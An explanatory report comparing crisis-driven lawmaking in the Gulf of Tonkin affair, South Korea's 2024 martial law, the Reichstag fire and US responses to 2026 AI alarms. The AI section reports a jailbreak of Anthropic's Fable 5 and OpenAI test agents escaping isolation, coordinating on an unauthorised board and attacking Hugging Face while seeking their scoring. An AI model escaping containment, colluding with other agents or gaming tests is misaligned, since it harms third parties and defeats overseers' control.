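There is much better evidence that officials lied about the circumstances of the attacks than that they lied about believing the attacks had happened. The administration said the North Vietnamese had fired first on August 2, although the Maddox had already fired three warning shots. McNamara also assured senators that the Navy had no connection with any South Vietnamese raids. The patrol and the raids did have separate commanders, but one purpose of the patrol was to gather information the raiders could use about coastal defences.

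Johnson exploited a policy window more than he manufactured one. But officials presented a doubtful report as certain and hid the raids that helped explain why North Vietnam might attack.

### A draft from the spring

Officials had drafted a resolution by May 1964, the New York Times reported in 1971 from the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. The draft was part of a plan that would lead to open bombing of North Vietnam. Officials had drawn up a list of targets at the same time, so Johnson could order air strikes on less than six hours' notice.

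On June 10 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote a memo on whether to ask Congress for general authority to act in the region. Wright and Kraemer quote his warning that the administration would face "disagreeable questions". Members might ask whether they were signing a blank check and what had changed to make a resolution necessary now. Bundy thought "in the absence of acute emergency" the administration could get a resolution only within the next three weeks. On June 15 he circulated a list of 14 questions about the resolution, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume I, Vietnam, 1964*.

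Johnson put the idea aside. He was running for president as the moderate alternative to Barry Goldwater, a Republican who wanted a tougher war, and feared that a public debate would spoil that image. After August 4 he could say what had changed, and Goldwater supported the air strikes. The final resolution refers to attacks on American ships, so someone must have revised the spring drafts. Even so, the administration began August with a draft much closer to a usable text than the Treasury's "Break the Glass" memo was in 2008.

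### Two days in Congress

Johnson told congressional leaders on the evening of August 4 that he would ask for a resolution, and he sent his request the next day. His message, printed in the Congressional Record's *Promoting the Maintenance of International Peace and Security in Southeast Asia*, cited similar resolutions on Formosa, the Middle East and Cuba, which made the request look almost routine.

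Committees of both chambers heard McNamara and other officials on August 6. Two Senate committees jointly approved the resolution by 31 votes to 1, and the House committee approved it by 29 to 0. On August 7 the House passed it by 416 to 0 after 40 minutes of debate, and the Senate passed it by 88 to 2 after nine hours of debate over two days, Kenworthy reported in *Congress Backs President on Southeast Asia Moves*. Johnson signed it on August 10, six days after the supposed attack.

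The resolution supported "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on US forces and prevent further aggression. It also declared the United States ready to use armed force, "as the President determines", to help allies covered by a regional defence treaty. Senator John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether this would let the president take the country into war. William Fulbright, the Arkansas Democrat managing the resolution in the Senate, said that was how he would interpret it.

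Gaylord Nelson, a Wisconsin Democrat, proposed amending the resolution to say that Congress wanted to avoid a direct military role. Fulbright agreed with the sentiment but refused the amendment because the House and Senate would have had to reconcile two texts. Feingold faced much the same argument in 2001.

Wayne Morse of Oregon and Ernest Gruening of Alaska, both Democrats, cast the only votes against the resolution. Morse argued that the United States had helped to provoke North Vietnam because the Maddox was patrolling near the scene of the raids. He also objected that Congress was giving the president its constitutional power to declare war before anyone knew what war it would be. In a later speech in the Congressional Record's *U.S. Involvement in Vietnam*, he said that press reports on the raids had confirmed his argument.

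Morse was right about the raids, but he could not prove it in August. Members did not have Herrick's messages, the raw intercepts or the ships' logs, so they had to rely on the officials who wanted the resolution.

Those officials had not finished checking either. Late on August 6, the day he testified, McNamara let the NSA know that its latest summary of the evidence was "insufficient for his purposes". That night the agency asked its listening posts for everything they had. The team aboard the Maddox replied within five hours that it had no intercepts proving an attack. By then it was early on August 7 in Washington, and Congress voted later that day.

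### From the resolution to its repeal

Johnson told an aide that the resolution was "like Grandma's nightshirt. It covers everything." He made little use of it until after the election. In February 1965, after an attack on an American base at Pleiku, he began a sustained bombing campaign, and he sent combat troops in March. At the war's peak, more than half a million Americans were serving in Vietnam. In 1967 Nicholas Katzenbach, a senior State Department official, told Fulbright's committee that the resolution and the regional treaty together were the "functional equivalent" of a declaration of war.

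The resolution had no fixed end date. It would expire when the president decided the region was secure, unless Congress ended it sooner by a concurrent resolution (U.S. Congress, 1964). The president cannot veto a concurrent resolution, so this was formally a stronger check than the one Congress later placed on the last $350 billion of the bank bailout. But once troops were fighting, members who wanted to withdraw the authority risked seeming to abandon the troops.

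Fulbright came to regret his part and reopened the question in hearings in February 1968. McNamara still maintained that the second attack had happened. The NSA gave the committee only material from its selective chronology, but even that failed to convince many senators. Congress repealed the resolution in a law that President Richard Nixon signed in January 1971. Nixon continued the war, claiming authority as commander in chief.

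### Three days to act, 41 years to expose

| Time after August 4, 1964 | Event |
|---|---|
| Same day | Johnson orders air strikes |
| 3 days | Congress passes the resolution |
| 3½ years | Senate hearings challenge the evidence |
| Nearly 6½ years | Repeal becomes law |
| 41 years | The NSA releases Hanyok's study and the first intercepts |

Herrick reported his doubts within hours, and the NSA had most of the contradictory intercepts within days, so a shortage of evidence explains little of the delay. But the files were secret, and the NSA had publicly committed itself to the claim that the attack happened. In 1972 its deputy director conceded privately to a Senate aide that the crucial message might refer to August 2.

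Even in the 2000s, senior NSA officials tried to block the release of Hanyok's study. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, they feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence used to justify the Iraq war. They relented after The New York Times reported the story. Ordinary mistakes and selective reporting produced the false evidence in 1964, but someone could now fabricate such evidence with AI.

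Some historians argue that the false report made little difference, because the administration wanted wider authority and would have found another occasion to ask for it. Hanyok accepts that later attacks, such as the one on the Bien Hoa air base in November 1964, could have provided a genuine basis. Members of Congress would then at least have been debating a real event, perhaps with more time and after the election. The search for debris in September suggests that even a two-day delay could have exposed the weakness of the August report.

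### The War Powers Resolution of 1973

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto on November 7, 1973, to recover some control over war. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. Unless Congress authorises the operation, the president must end it within 60 days, or 90 if the troops need the extra time to withdraw safely.

The law also let Congress order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision on a similar provision left that power in serious doubt. Presidents have often disputed the 60-day limit or read it narrowly. In 2011, for example, the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" and continued it past the deadline without a vote.

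Even full compliance with the War Powers Resolution would not have prevented what happened in August 1964. The law restrains a president who fights without Congress's approval, but Johnson had that approval within three days. The law does not require an independent check of the evidence before Congress votes, and it sets no end date for the authority Congress grants. The open-ended military force authorization of September 2001 explicitly met the law's requirements.

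## South Korea's martial law of December 2024: ended in six hours

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on live television at 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024. It was the country's first martial law in more than 40 years. Yoon used a standing emergency power, so he could send soldiers out the same evening, unlike Lyndon Johnson, who had needed a vote of Congress in 1964.

No attack or disaster preceded the declaration of martial law. Yoon's conservative party had lost the parliamentary election that April, and the opposition majority in the National Assembly was cutting his budget and repeatedly trying to impeach his officials. In his speech, he called his opponents "anti-state forces" and said he was protecting the country from North Korea's communists.

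### The night of December 3 to 4

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law |
| About 10:50 p.m. | Police begin closing the gates of the National Assembly |
| About 11:25 p.m. | The army issues a decree banning political activity |
| About 11:50 p.m. | Helicopters land special forces soldiers in the grounds |
| About 12:30 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
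| 1:01 a.m. | The Assembly votes 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law |
| About 4:30 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will comply, and his cabinet lifts the order |

The decree banned all activity by the Assembly, local councils and political parties, as well as protests and strikes. It put the media under military control and ordered trainee doctors who had walked out of their hospitals to return within 48 hours. South Korea's constitution allows restrictions on speech and assembly under martial law, but it gives the president no power to shut down the legislature.

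Members of the Assembly had to reach the chamber before the soldiers did. For about half an hour police let in people with Assembly passes, but then the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, ordered a complete blockade. Yoon had phoned him six times, according to *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the Korea Herald's translation of the Constitutional Court's verdict. Some members, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed the perimeter fence, while others never got in.

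Inside, staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. Members shouted at Woo to hurry, but he refused to open the vote until the motion was formally ready because he did not want to give Yoon a reason to call it invalid. Eighteen of the 190 members who voted belonged to Yoon's party.

### The rule that let a majority end it

Article 77 of the constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members demands it. The Assembly has 300 members, so 151 votes are enough. The president cannot veto the demand, and the article does not require a committee stage, approval by a second chamber or a court ruling.

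By contrast, opponents of the last $350 billion of the US bank bailout would in practice have needed two-thirds of both chambers to block it. The Korean rule also let members act on the first night.

The rule works only if members can meet, so the blockade mattered a great deal. It also sets no deadline for the president to comply and does not forbid a second declaration. Most of the troops began to leave soon after the vote, but Yoon waited almost three and a half hours to respond. He explained on television that too few ministers had arrived for a cabinet meeting. According to the indictment, he told a commander after the vote to carry on, because he could declare martial law two or three more times. Yoon denies this.

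In July 2025 the Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to bar soldiers and police from entering its grounds without the speaker's permission or obstructing its members. The amendment left the martial law power narrower than before, which is the opposite of a ratchet effect.

### Soldiers, crowds and cameras

The Constitutional Court gave the constitution only part of the credit for the end of martial law. It attributed the National Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

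Some of this passivity came from individual officers. A colonel who controlled the restricted airspace over central Seoul withheld permission for the helicopters because nobody would tell him their purpose, delaying them by about 40 minutes. Another colonel told reinforcements to stop before crossing a bridge to the Assembly. Without the helicopter delay, soldiers would probably have arrived while most members were still on their way. AI systems doing these officers' work might have removed that delay.

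Thousands of people also gathered outside, and some blocked soldiers and vehicles with their bodies. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* reports that the troops hesitated, which gave lawmakers time to assemble. It adds that the young paratroopers had grown up with films and novels about earlier military rule. Television stations and mobile networks kept working, so the soldiers knew the country was watching. Prosecutors allege that Yoon told his interior minister to cut off power and water to several critical news organisations around midnight, but nobody did so.

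Conscience was one reason the soldiers held back, but the leaders had also tried to limit live ammunition and physical force, as the court that later convicted Yoon of insurrection accepted. It is therefore hard to tell how the same soldiers would have responded to an order to shoot.

The 190 to 0 vote was also closer than it looks, because the motion would have failed if 40 of those members had been stuck outside. Yoon apparently understood this. The Constitutional Court found that he told the special forces commander there did not seem to be a quorum yet, and that the commander's men should break down the doors and drag out the people inside.

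### What Yoon's side had prepared

Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister, testified that he had written the decree himself, modelling it on those of earlier martial law governments. Yoon's lawyers told the Constitutional Court that Kim had carelessly copied the ban on the Assembly from an example dating from when presidents could still dissolve parliament, and that Yoon had overlooked it. Kim's lawyers denied that it was a mistake. In either case, the decree was written before the announcement, and Yoon had read it closely enough to have a curfew removed.

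Other people also knew in advance. Yoon summoned Cho and the Seoul police chief to a safe house a few hours before the declaration, according to Newsday's report on the Constitutional Court's later ruling against Cho. Two days earlier, Noh Sang-won, a retired head of military intelligence, had met serving officers in a burger restaurant to discuss seizing the offices of the National Election Commission, which Yoon suspected of covering up election fraud. Police later found a notebook of Noh's that mentioned provoking a North Korean attack near the disputed sea border.

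The cabinet had almost no warning. Yoon briefly explained his purpose to the prime minister and nine ministers just before the broadcast. The Constitutional Court held that this did not count as the deliberation the law requires.

### The drones over Pyongyang

The most serious allegation concerns October 2024, two months before the declaration. That month, North Korea said drones from the South had dropped leaflets over Pyongyang, and it displayed a crashed drone. South Korea's military would not say whether it had sent them.

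A special prosecutor, Cho Eun-suk, charged in November 2025 that Yoon had ordered the flights to provoke a military response that he could use to justify martial law. Prosecutors also argued that the crash had revealed secret information about operations and equipment, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Their evidence included notes from the phone of Yeo In-hyung, who ran the military's counterintelligence command. One note from mid-October said it was necessary either to create an unstable situation or to seize an opportunity that arose, which is almost exactly the difference between manufacturing a crisis and exploiting one. Yoon's defence argued that the flights were a legitimate response to the thousands of rubbish-filled balloons that North Korea had been sending south.

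In June 2026, the trial court sentenced Yoon to 30 years in prison. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the Seoul High Court reduced this to 23 years on December 4, 2026. The appeal judges read the crime of "benefiting the enemy" more narrowly, as requiring actual harm to the country's military interests, and overturned part of the verdict. They still found that Yoon had approved the drone flights to create the conditions for martial law, and called the attempt to trigger a provocation "highly reprehensible".

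Two courts have therefore accepted the central allegation, though the Supreme Court could still overturn the result. Outsiders can do little to check the courts' reasoning. The judges closed the hearings when the trial began, according to the news agency Newsis' *Timeline* (2026).

If the courts are right, Yoon tried to manufacture a crisis and failed. North Korea made threats and blew up roads near the border, but it did not attack. Yoon declared martial law anyway, citing a budget dispute and a theory about election fraud as the emergency. Koreans could see for themselves that there was no attack, which Congress could not do after the reported Gulf of Tonkin attack in 1964.

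### Allegations, findings and answers

| Subject | Prosecutors' allegation | Courts' findings so far | Yoon's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of martial law | To overthrow the constitutional order and expand his power | He intended to paralyse the Assembly for a considerable time | It was a warning to the public about an opposition that had made government impossible |
| Troops at the Assembly | They went to stop the vote and arrest political leaders | He ordered the removal of members, and officials tried to locate leaders for arrest | They used no violence against members or citizens, and he ordered none |
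| Advance planning | He prepared a pretext and a takeover | He led a common plan, but not a very careful one | He planned no insurrection |
| Drone flights | He wanted to provoke North Korea | He approved them to create the conditions for martial law | They were a response to the balloons |

The findings on planning come from separate trials on different charges. They can be compatible, because someone can spend months looking for a pretext for martial law and still organise the night of the declaration badly.

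The Constitutional Court rejected Yoon's argument about a "warning" because martial law has no such purpose, and because even a real deadlock did not amount to the kind of crisis the constitution requires. The judges criticised the opposition for making little effort to compromise, but said Yoon should have used the ordinary remedies, such as sending bills back to the Assembly.

The criminal court refused to treat every unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection, because that might deter future presidents from using the army against a genuine threat. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the conviction depended on Yoon's intent to use force to stop the Assembly from working.

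Yoon replied in his appeal that a blockade of a few hours could not have disabled the Assembly for any considerable time. This is his best argument, since the harm was brief, but it was brief because enough members got past the police. The decree that banned the Assembly's work had no end date.

### Impeachment and trials

A first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on December 7, 2024, because most of his party boycotted the vote. A week later the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85, which suspended him from office. The Constitutional Court heard 16 witnesses and removed him by 8 votes to 0 on April 4, 2025. The court took 111 days, longer than in either of the two earlier presidential impeachments, according to the judge Eungi Hong in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. Lee Jae-myung, leader of the opposition Democratic Party, won the election that followed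 in June.

The criminal cases are slower, and many are still open. On February 19, 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection; prosecutors had asked for the death penalty. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that Kim received 30 years, Noh 18 and Cho 12, and that the judges acquitted two others because the evidence did not show that they shared the plot's purpose. Prosecutors requested a death sentence again on appeal, and the ruling is due on January 26, 2027.

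Two of Yoon's nine criminal cases are final, according to the news agency News1's *Two Years After Martial Law* (2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence, mainly for obstructing his own arrest. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) notes that this was the first of the martial law cases to reach a Supreme Court ruling. In November his acquittal on a perjury charge became final.

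On November 19, 2026, the Supreme Court sent back the case of Han Duck-soo, the former prime minister, whose sentence had already fallen from 23 years to 15. It required strict proof that he had meant to subvert the constitution at the time of each act, and it rejected the finding that he had committed a crime by helping to make the cabinet meeting look proper. Lee's party, whose members stopped martial law, responded by starting an effort to impeach the chief justice, News1 reports.

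### The Reichstag fire of 1933

Germany in 1933 shows what can happen when nobody can use such a rule. On the evening of February 27, four weeks after Adolf Hitler became chancellor and six days before an election, fire destroyed the chamber of the Reichstag, the German parliament. Police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a 24-year-old Dutch former communist, inside the building. The government announced that a communist uprising had begun.

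The next day President Paul von Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press, allowed detention without charge and let the national government take over the states. Officials could write it within hours partly because they could copy from earlier emergency decrees. Police arrested thousands of communists, and the Nazis and their allies won a narrow majority in the March 5 election.

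The Enabling Act followed on March 23, 24 days after the fire. It let the cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. It needed a two-thirds majority and passed by 444 votes to 94. All the Social Democrats who were present voted against it. The government had arrested or driven into hiding all 81 communist deputies and some of the Social Democrats, and armed Nazi stormtroopers stood in the hall.

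Article 48 of Germany's constitution, much like South Korea's rule, required the president to withdraw emergency measures if the Reichstag demanded it. But the president could also dissolve the Reichstag, as Hindenburg had done in 1930 after it revoked one of his decrees, and no parliament was sitting on the night of the Reichstag fire. Afterward the government controlled the majority, and no court or other body could reverse the decree or the Enabling Act. The Act was set to expire after four years, but a Reichstag made up only of Nazi members and their guests renewed it twice, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943. South Korea's 1987 constitution gives the president no power to dissolve the Assembly, so Yoon could only try to keep its members out.

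Historians still disagree about who set the fire. Most accept the case made around 1960 by Fritz Tobias, a German civil servant and amateur historian, that van der Lubbe acted alone. Van der Lubbe consistently said so, and he had tried to burn three other Berlin buildings two days earlier. In 2014 the American historian Benjamin Carter Hett argued that stormtroopers were probably involved. He doubted that one man with poor eyesight and a few packets of firelighters could have set the huge chamber ablaze in about a quarter of an hour, and he pointed out that Tobias had relied on former Gestapo officers with good reasons to lie. In 2019 journalists published a sworn statement from 1955 by a former stormtrooper, who said he had driven van der Lubbe to the building and that it already smelled of burning. The statement is late testimony from one man and has not settled the matter.

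The decree and the Enabling Act would have had the same effect whether Hitler exploited a crisis, as Tobias argued, or his followers manufactured it, as Hett argued. Hitler's government already controlled the police, and it had a real fire to show the public. Yoon had soldiers and a finished decree, but the provocation he is found to have sought never came, and the Assembly met before his soldiers could stop it.

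## The AI alarms of 2026: an order in 90 minutes, a Congress that stalled

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and by that night nobody could use them. In July, AI agents run by Anthropic's rival OpenAI broke into another company's systems. In September, researchers who had built such systems warned publicly that AI might kill everyone. By early December, Congress still had not passed a broad AI law. The Commerce Department had an existing power it could stretch to cover the problem, whereas members of Congress had not agreed on which of several bills to pass and faced a president who opposed regulation.

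### From Amazon's report to the letter

Anthropic's Mythos models can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company had repeatedly said that such models were too dangerous for the general public, so from April it gave Mythos only to selected organisations, to help them fix their systems. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards, including small AI systems called classifiers that block dangerous requests.

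Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

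| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| Thursday, June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| Friday, June 12, about 1 p.m. | By Anthropic's account, an official phones and gives it 90 minutes to take the models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| Friday, June 26 | The department lets approved partners use Mythos 5 |
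| Tuesday, June 30 | The department withdraws the controls |

The 90-minute figure, which comes from a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), was a deadline for Anthropic. The letter arrived more than four hours after the call. The government took about a day to decide, from Jassy's conversation with Bessent to a binding order.

The letter used an export rule to require a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This covered people living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the order would force the models offline, he phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night. Lutnick answered that this was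 the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Officials could act within a day partly because at least one agency already wanted the measure when Amazon's report gave the government an occasion for it. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China.

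### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, gave the government's account that weekend. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that they imposed the controls reluctantly after Amodei refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes Sacks saying the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

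Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. If Anthropic was right about how dangerous Mythos was, a jailbreak that got around Fable's safeguards could do great damage before anyone fixed them. The news site Semafor reported that the government also suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, according to Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. The basis for this suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks.

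Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later denied that the department had simply reacted to Jassy. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee in July, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks, but he did not describe the results.

Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaw was trivial. The company wrote that the letter gave no details, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, and several weaker models found the same ones in Anthropic's later tests. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one vulnerability, but every model Anthropic tried could do the same. The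 company argued that no developer can prevent all jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop every new release.

Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic about how serious the flaw was. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Other security experts made a similar point in an open letter. The jailbreak was therefore probably minor. But Anthropic ran the comparison with weaker models itself, and that comparison cannot show how much a more skilled attacker might have got out of Fable. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of attacks.

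The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. An official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, while the company's source said it had heard nothing about a security threat before the ultimatum.

Critics suspected that a grudge lay behind the June order. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) recounts that in February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hegseth celebrated the June order, but Sacks denied any connection. Another official said the government had singled out Anthropic because no other model on the market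 had reached Mythos's level. The public evidence fits either explanation, and a process with published criteria would have made them easier to tell apart.

### A 2018 law, used in a new way

The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. The first is a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

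The department can impose such a requirement through a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. It had often sent these letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but those letters concerned particular customers. The Anthropic order covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth that Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls unprecedented.

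Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments examine applications for export licences, but he said that "is informed" letters do not require the same process. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already questioned this in a letter of June 18, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They pointed to a part of the 2018 act that requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology. In his answer, Kessler described the department's usual practice with such letters but did not explain why that part of the act would not apply.

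It was also doubtful that anyone had exported anything. Fable's users receive answers to their questions, but the model stays on a server. The department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Congress was still considering the bill when the executive claimed that power by sending the letter. The bill would hardly have been necessary if the department already had the authority.

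Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after the letter became public, calls the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain". A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the department withdrew the controls a week later, while the case was pending. That left the legal question open and the department free to try the same method again.

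### The withdrawal, and what the government kept

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. According to the government's account in Axios, the company wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem, but the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation said its changes were not good enough. Anthropic then trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests.

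The government lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to an approved group of US companies and agencies, which numbered more than 100 according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic agreed to tell officials about malicious activity, watch for security risks and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic also promised to let officials test its most capable models before release, and to supply staff and computing power for the tests.

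Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI developers to voluntarily share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. In July, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, concludes that the United States was running a licensing system for advanced AI while officially denying it, with rules that officials seemed to invent as they went along. In early July, OpenAI was holding back its next model, GPT-5.6, during daily talks with the government. The original restriction had disappeared completely, but it had a ratchet effect even without a legal text, because every developer had learned what the department could do in an afternoon.

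Kahn reports that businesses, especially in Europe, began to doubt whether they could rely on American models for anything essential.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that should have isolated them. They broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

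This was a much better candidate for a focusing event than Amazon's report because it was sudden, caused real harm, and suggested that worse could follow. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that by July 23 members of the House had unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The House did not vote on the idea before its summer break or in the weeks after.

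### The alarm of September

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months and given up shares in the company, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also some Republicans, then called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for more government oversight.

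Passing a bill in the Senate took 60 votes, so cooperation between the parties mattered. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, demanded a vote on their bill to test advanced AI. Their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), cited "rogue AI agent swarms", a clear reference to events like the Hugging Face attack. Both senators had proposed their programme before that attack, so they were attaching a finished proposal to a new problem, as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do.

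By mid-September Congress had at least five competing proposals. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes most of them.

| Sponsors | Main content | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), House | Large developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risks; federal law overrides state laws on AI development for three years | Some Democrats and safety groups object to overriding the states |
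| Hawley and Blumenthal, Senate | The Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control | Sponsors ask leaders for a vote |
| Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican), House | Powerful models must have a kill switch, and the Department of Homeland Security can order shutdowns | Lieu seeks support |
| John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), Senate | Builds on their earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability | No public text |
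| Bernie Sanders (independent), Senate, and Greg Casar (Democrat), House | Bans superintelligent AI and pauses advanced development | Introduced that month |

### Why no bill moved

Congress had several bills when it stalled in 2026, but its members had not agreed on a text to amend. In 2001 and 2008, the administration gave Congress one text, and members argued about how to change it. The 2026 bills gave the main job to different departments, and the most comprehensive one divided supporters of regulation because it would also stop states from making their own rules.

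The president's opposition probably mattered more. In 1964, 2001 and 2008 the White House or its officials asked for the law and pressed for a quick vote. In September 2026 Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The June letter was an example of that power. An executive that can switch off a model with a letter has little reason to ask Congress for a statute, which might also limit when it can do so.

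House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, and warned that a moratorium would give China the lead. Johnson largely controls what reaches the House floor, so members who disagreed could make speeches and write letters but not easily force a vote. In the Senate, Thune, the majority leader, favoured his bill with Klobuchar but did not know whether it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, doubted that anything would be ready for a vote.

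Delay was easy because the House had four working days left before a six-week recess and the November 3 elections. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027, when they hoped to control at least one chamber.

Members also disagreed about whether there was an emergency. Coxon's warning was a forecast, and one senior Democrat told Solender privately, "I think he's wrong." The Hugging Face attack had already done harm, but it did not affect most voters' lives. In 2008, by contrast, companies were telling the Treasury they might not be able to pay their workers. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment" (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026).

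Little had changed by early December. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In December, Sanders was still calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Any bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

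### AI companies as authors of AI law

The companies that caused the alarm were also writing proposals for dealing with it. Days before the June letter, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated this principle in its statement on the order and complained that the department had not followed it.

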